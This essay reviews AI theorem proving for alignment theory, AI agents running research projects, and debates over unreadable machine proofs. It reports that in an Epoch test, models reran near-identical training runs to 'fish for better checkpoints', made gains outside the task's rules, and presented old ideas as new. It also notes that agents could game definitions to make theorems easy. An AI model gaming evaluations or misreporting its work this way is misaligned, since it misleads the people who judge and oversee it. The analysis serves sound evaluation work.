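| Several results that share a doubtful assumption | Easier to spot if the assumption is an explicit hypothesis |
| Tests that don't measure what people care about | No effect |
| Wrong estimates of how the evidence is correlated | No effect, although Lean can check the calculation |

In the example of the ten papers, a prover could verify the step from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, but someone would have to notice the shared theory and estimate how likely it is to be wrong. One strong theorem with a few explicit assumptions would make this easier, because there would be fewer pieces of evidence to combine. This is a good reason to want the guarantees that Resolution is seeking.

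Checking proofs may also shift errors into the definitions. If developers reward agents for theorems that pass the kernel, the agents can't gain from a false proof, but they can still gain from a definition that makes the theorem easy. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on the definitions.

### What happens when AI does a whole research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the agent's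 version as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled almost all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of hours of computation, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help, which its reviewer called "proof by example".

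AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. One grader, Africa, had already predicted that AI would lack this kind of judgement. Still, neither paper was borderline.

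*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that didn't depend on reviewers' opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

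Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models also presented old or useless ideas as new.

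Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the right idea wasn't enough, so part of the difficulty in experimental machine learning is making the idea work.

In both tests, people had supplied the question. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The study concludes that forming important questions is the step that now needs the most work. This is the most direct evidence for Africa's view,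 but it is weak because nobody compared the AI reviewers' verdicts with human ones.

AI can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR studied Anthropic and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. People there still make many of the choices. A similar speedup in alignment theory would be very useful, even if AI agents never learned to pick good questions.

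The agents in these studies weren't asked to prove theorems, so the results are only indirect evidence in the dispute, but they do show where a proof assistant would help. An agent can answer a critical review by adding a caveat, but if someone else has set the Lean statement, the agent must either prove it or leave a `sorry`. If the agent chooses the statement, however, it can keep weakening the theorem until a proof goes through, much like adding caveats. The filter in Resolution's argument therefore works best after a person has decided what to prove.

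### Can cheap proofs improve definitions?

A middle position is that researchers find good definitions partly by trying to prove things about bad ones. RESI, an institute that cryptographers founded in August 2026 to work on safe superintelligence, takes this approach. Its founders expect definitions and constructions to develop together, and some impossibility results to show that a problem needs restating.

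In cryptography, for example, the obvious definition of perfect obfuscation is that someone who has a program's scrambled code can learn no more than someone who can only run the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Roughly, they designed a program that reveals a secret when its input is any program that behaves the same way it does. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can learn the secret by running the program with that code as input, but someone who can only run the program has no suitable code to give it.

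The same paper proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. The refutation showed that the field needed a new definition, but people still had to invent one, and another 12 years passed before anyone proposed a plausible way to achieve it for general programs. A good prover might have shortened those 12 years.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in alignment. Suppose a researcher defines an honest AI as one that never asserts anything it considers less than 60 per cent likely, and asks a prover to show that an honest AI's assertions can all be true together. The prover could quickly find a counterexample in a fair lottery with three tickets and one winner. The AI can assert of each ticket that it will lose, since each claim is 67 per cent likely, but one of the three claims must be false. With 100 tickets, the same argument works for a threshold of 99 per cent,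 and with enough tickets it works for any threshold below certainty. The researcher would therefore learn within minutes that the definition can't be fixed by choosing a higher threshold short of certainty.

But suppose an AI selling a used car mentions the new brakes but not the failing engine. The AI meets the definition at any threshold, and every theorem about the definition is still true. A prover could expose this problem only if someone had already defined what it means to mislead a buyer.

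Finding a counterexample doesn't always lead to a better definition. A contributor switched to a weaker version of the natural latents statement because Claude found a counterexample to the stricter one, but Meta's agents kept a badly defined operation after finding counterexamples to lemmas about it.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most when a definition is contradictory, impossible to satisfy, or inconsistent with something researchers already believe. It doesn't reveal when a consistent definition describes the wrong thing. Africa also leaves room for this middle position. He lists better ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into testable predictions, among the developments that could suddenly make formalization easier to automate.

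### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether the bottleneck is proving or choosing what to prove by adapting Kirgis and colleagues' method. They could collect, say, 20 unpublished papers in alignment theory and give some AI agents only the informal question from each paper. Other agents would also get the paper's definitions, and the rest would get the exact theorem statements too. Each paper's authors would then judge whether each agent had answered the question.

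If agents succeeded on 2 papers with the question alone, 14 with the definitions and 15 with the theorem statements, definitions would be the scarce input. Scores of 2, 3 and 15 would mean that the hard part is deciding which theorem to prove about a given definition, which would also support Africa's side. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 would mean that proving is still a serious constraint. If agents did well with only the informal question, neither side would be right about what is scarce.

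To test the middle position, the researchers could give a second set of agents only the informal question and no prover. People who didn't know which agents had the prover would then compare the two sets of definitions. If the definitions were about equally good, easy refutation would matter less than its supporters hope.

Nobody has run this experiment yet, but the backlog of open questions gives a rough indication, because work piles up in front of a bottleneck. Alignment researchers have a few exact statements that still need a proof, such as the one about a judge who must read log₂ n + 6 bits, and many important questions that still need a definition. This favours Africa's view for now, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers have little reason to write out exact conjectures if they don't expect anyone to prove them.

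Resolution now has the money to change that. Proving will be the bottleneck if its researchers write hundreds of precise statements they care about and its provers can't keep up. If the provers settle each statement in a few days and then have nothing to prove for months, the bottleneck will be choosing what to prove.

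## Is a proof useful to alignment if nobody understands it?

If AI provers start proving or disproving alignment researchers' statements within days, the researchers will soon have more proofs than they can read. That doesn't matter when a theorem serves as a certificate, because then it only has to be true and correctly stated. Suppose a company runs its AI agents in a sandbox that comes with a proof that they can read only permitted files. The engineers can rely on the proof without understanding how it works, as long as they know that the proof assistant's kernel accepted it, that the statement means what they think it means, and that its assumptions hold on their machines.

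Often, though, developers will want to apply a theorem to a system that only roughly meets its assumptions. They then have to use the theorem as a guide, which usually requires someone to understand why it is true.

### What a reader can get from a proof

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted set of actions, and a theorem limits how often it can cause harm. If a human trader causes a crash one time in a thousand and q is 0.1, a quantilizer that picks from the trader's actions causes a crash at most one time in a hundred. But a trained neural network will only approximate a quantilizer, and if we know only that the theorem is true, we have no guarantee about an approximation.

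Someone who has read the proof can say more about a network that only approximates the quantilizer. The proof's main step is that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If the network exceeds this limit by at most 10 per cent on every action, the same argument gives a crash rate of at most 1.1 in a hundred. Matching the exact quantilizer's choice most of the time gives weaker protection. A network that does so 98 per cent of the time could crash the other 2 per cent of the time, for a total crash rate of up to 3 in a hundred.

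The reader also notices that the argument never uses the ranking of the actions. A network that ranks them badly will be less useful, but the bound still holds. An engineer who knows this will worry less about the rankings and look for actions that the network takes far more often than people do.

A prover can supply some of this knowledge without anyone reading the proof. A researcher can delete one assumption at a time from the Lean statement and ask for either a new proof or a counterexample. The quantilizer bound in Lean is still true without the assumption that the trusted probabilities aren't negative, and without the upper limit on q. It is false without the assumption that the costs aren't negative, so this assumption is the one to check in a real system.

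Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, sees a similar benefit for statistics, where theorems are often stated "under the usual regularity conditions" without listing them. Formalizing such a theorem forces people to state each condition and can reveal hidden dependencies. But deleting assumptions shows only which ones are necessary. To learn what happens when an assumption nearly holds, someone has to pose a new theorem, such as the one with the 10 per cent margin, and that's much easier after understanding the old one.

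### A readable proof that was wrong

The natural latents conjecture has had a readable proof that was wrong and a correct proof that nobody had read closely.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the theorem partly to confirm that the cleaner, deterministic definition wouldn't leave out too many real cases. Once they thought they had a proof, they rewrote an older paper around that definition "without sacrificing generality". They lost this justification when the proof failed. Lorell's Lean proof restores it, up to a constant factor, even if nobody understands the proof.

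They also wanted to use the theorem on data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes a plan to search datasets for stochastic latents and then calculate the corresponding deterministic ones. Knowing that a deterministic latent exists isn't enough to calculate it. If two observations have ten possible values each, there are 100 pairs of values and more than 10^115 ways to sort them into groups, so nobody can try them all. Lorell has said he would very much like a constructive proof, meaning one that gives a method for finding the latent.

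The wrong proof from 2025 came closer to offering one. Readers could tell from it what kind of latent to expect, because it constructed the latent by merging values of the original latent. One reader tried the idea on an example in which the temperature determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. A reply said that merging would probably leave only two values, one for the temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the temperatures at which it doesn't. Another comment pointed out that this works only if the goose pimples start at about the same temperature as the fog.

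Wentworth and Lorell also knew that the step that turned out to be false, the resampling step, was the one that mattered most. They called it "load bearing" because when they had optimized latents numerically without first removing one of the redundancy errors, the results often lacked the structure that the proof relied on.

### What readers wanted from the Lean proof

Lorell offered no prose version of his Lean proof and said he hadn't gone through its internals carefully, which he considered both a drawback and an attraction of working in Lean. One reader asked why such a simple statement had no common-sense proof. The reader suggested that a theory might be missing in whose language the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might be not quite the right one. The Lean code might then contain clues to the missing concepts or to a more natural conjecture. Lorell replied that he had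 no idea, but hoped a simpler proof would help.

Another participant expected more insight from a proof with a nearly optimal constant, and we can see why. Proofs of this kind of bound are chains of inequalities, each of which may be loose. If the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 1,771 could include almost ten steps that each lose a factor of 2, and those steps may have little to do with why the theorem is true. If a proof gets very close to the true constant, almost every step has to describe the worst case accurately.

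By this standard, the later proofs should be more informative, and people have learned a little from them. The constant is now below 7, in a proof that its author rewrote as a single argument with a blueprint (a readable outline linked to the Lean code). A contributor has also published a proof, in prose and in Lean, that a constant of 2 is enough when each observation has only two possible values. An example built on a circle of 30 points shows that the general constant must be above 2. The worst cases therefore need observations with more than two possible values, which the earlier constant of 1,771 could not have shown.

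However, nobody in the discussion has reported finding a missing theory or a more natural conjecture in these proofs. People may not have looked hard enough yet. One reader, who had spent weeks trying to get a proof from Claude without success, promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

### The same argument among mathematicians

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until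 they could go in a textbook. AI companies announce solutions in a rush, and the medallists fear that nobody will do this follow-up work.

The number of papers makes this fear reasonable. According to Xena, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Listening to a half-hour talk on each would take 361 hours. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, so the certificates are worth having too.

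Some mathematicians disagree with the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that there is a crisis but says that some mathematicians have always solved problems in order to understand, while others have sought understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't think either group is wrong. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further, calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and pointing out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for the number of results they produce.

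One possible remedy is to change those rewards. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants new and compelling explanations of results to earn the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead requires a video explanation with every paper submitted to its 2027 conference. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organizers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear and talk for 20 to 30 minutes about the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties, although AI can help prepare the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper just because the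 talk is poor.

These rules would apply to many papers on debate protocols, since much of that theory is complexity theory. The video is a weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that AI helped write, and nobody asks questions. The organizers call their policies experiments. Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

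### Can someone explain the proof later?

A checked proof stays valid, so people can use a theorem now and work out why it's true later. They can also simplify the proof without worrying about introducing a gap, because the kernel would reject it. Contributors tightened the natural latents proof this way, with AI doing much of the work. Simpler proofs of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also soon followed the original.

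Proofs by AI can sometimes teach mathematicians something directly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil and his colleagues gave a system based on Google's Gemini a simple case of a problem in algebraic geometry. Vakil says the proof was elegant and revealed a structure they hadn't noticed, which showed them how to prove a much more general result. They sketched the general proof, and the AI filled in the details.

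In another case, five mathematicians used a DeepMind system to look for complicated structures among the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. It wrote a program of about 50 lines. One of them noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2, and this was short enough to analyse by hand. The AI had produced the example, but the mathematicians had to work out that it contained high-dimensional cubes, which had gone unnoticed for 50 years.

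People chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often AI explanations work. There are also large proofs that nobody has explained yet, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis.

An explanation can also be wrong when the proof is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's prose solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean proof and found that the two arguments don't correspond. The kernel checks only the Lean proof, so passing that check isn't evidence that the prose argument works. The same would be true of an explanation that an AI wrote for an existing proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than Turing's halting problem. That result is less of a worry when explaining a Lean proof, because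 the Lean text isn't ambiguous.

One way to test an explanation is to use it to predict which similar statements are true, and then give those statements to a prover. When Claude Opus 5 refuted the stricter version of the natural latents theorem, it explained why its counterexample fails once the errors are added into one total. The same reasoning applies to a weighted total, so Claude suggested that the theorem might also hold when mediation errors count for more or less than redundancy errors. This prediction is precise enough for a prover to test.

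### A deadline, and systems that other people build

The path from solution to textbook that the declaration describes takes years, and the medallists note that some ideas need decades or centuries to come into general use, but alignment researchers may not have that long. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps more clearly than other scientists, that the speed of development is very worrying.

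Understanding a single theory paper can take a lot of effort, even when a person wrote it. Other researchers had already published at least four posts explaining Sam Eisenstat's paper on condensation, a theory of latent variables related to data compression. In November, Harwood (2026) began another series with *Condensation* because several people had told him they found the paper hard to read. This first post takes 27 minutes to read and doesn't reach the main theorems. A small field can't do this for hundreds of theorems a year, so it will have to leave most of them as certificates.

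But alignment researchers also depend on explanations in a way that number theorists don't. Every prime number meets the definition of a prime exactly, whereas companies don't design their AI systems to satisfy the assumptions of alignment theorems. For example, Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that concepts translate requires identical predictions, but a person and a real AI system will disagree about some things. Anyone applying the theorem needs to know whether small disagreements make the translation slightly inaccurate or useless.

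An explanation can be useful even if people can't read it. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, argues that explaining complex behaviour in neural networks would be a major advance in alignment and one of the most important contributions mathematics could make to AI safety. In ARC's plan, an algorithm uses an explanation to estimate how a network will behave on new inputs. The explanation could be millions of lines long, as long as people understood the algorithm well enough to trust the estimate.

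When people have to apply a theorem themselves, its authors can at least make the assumptions easy to find. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical paper about an AI designed to make honest predictions without pursuing goals, has separate sections on what it establishes, what it doesn't, and the scope of its key assumptions. It then discusses objections to parts of the argument, such as the claim that deceptive predictors are exponentially rare. A developer who doubts that claim can see where the safety argument relies on it without reading every proof.
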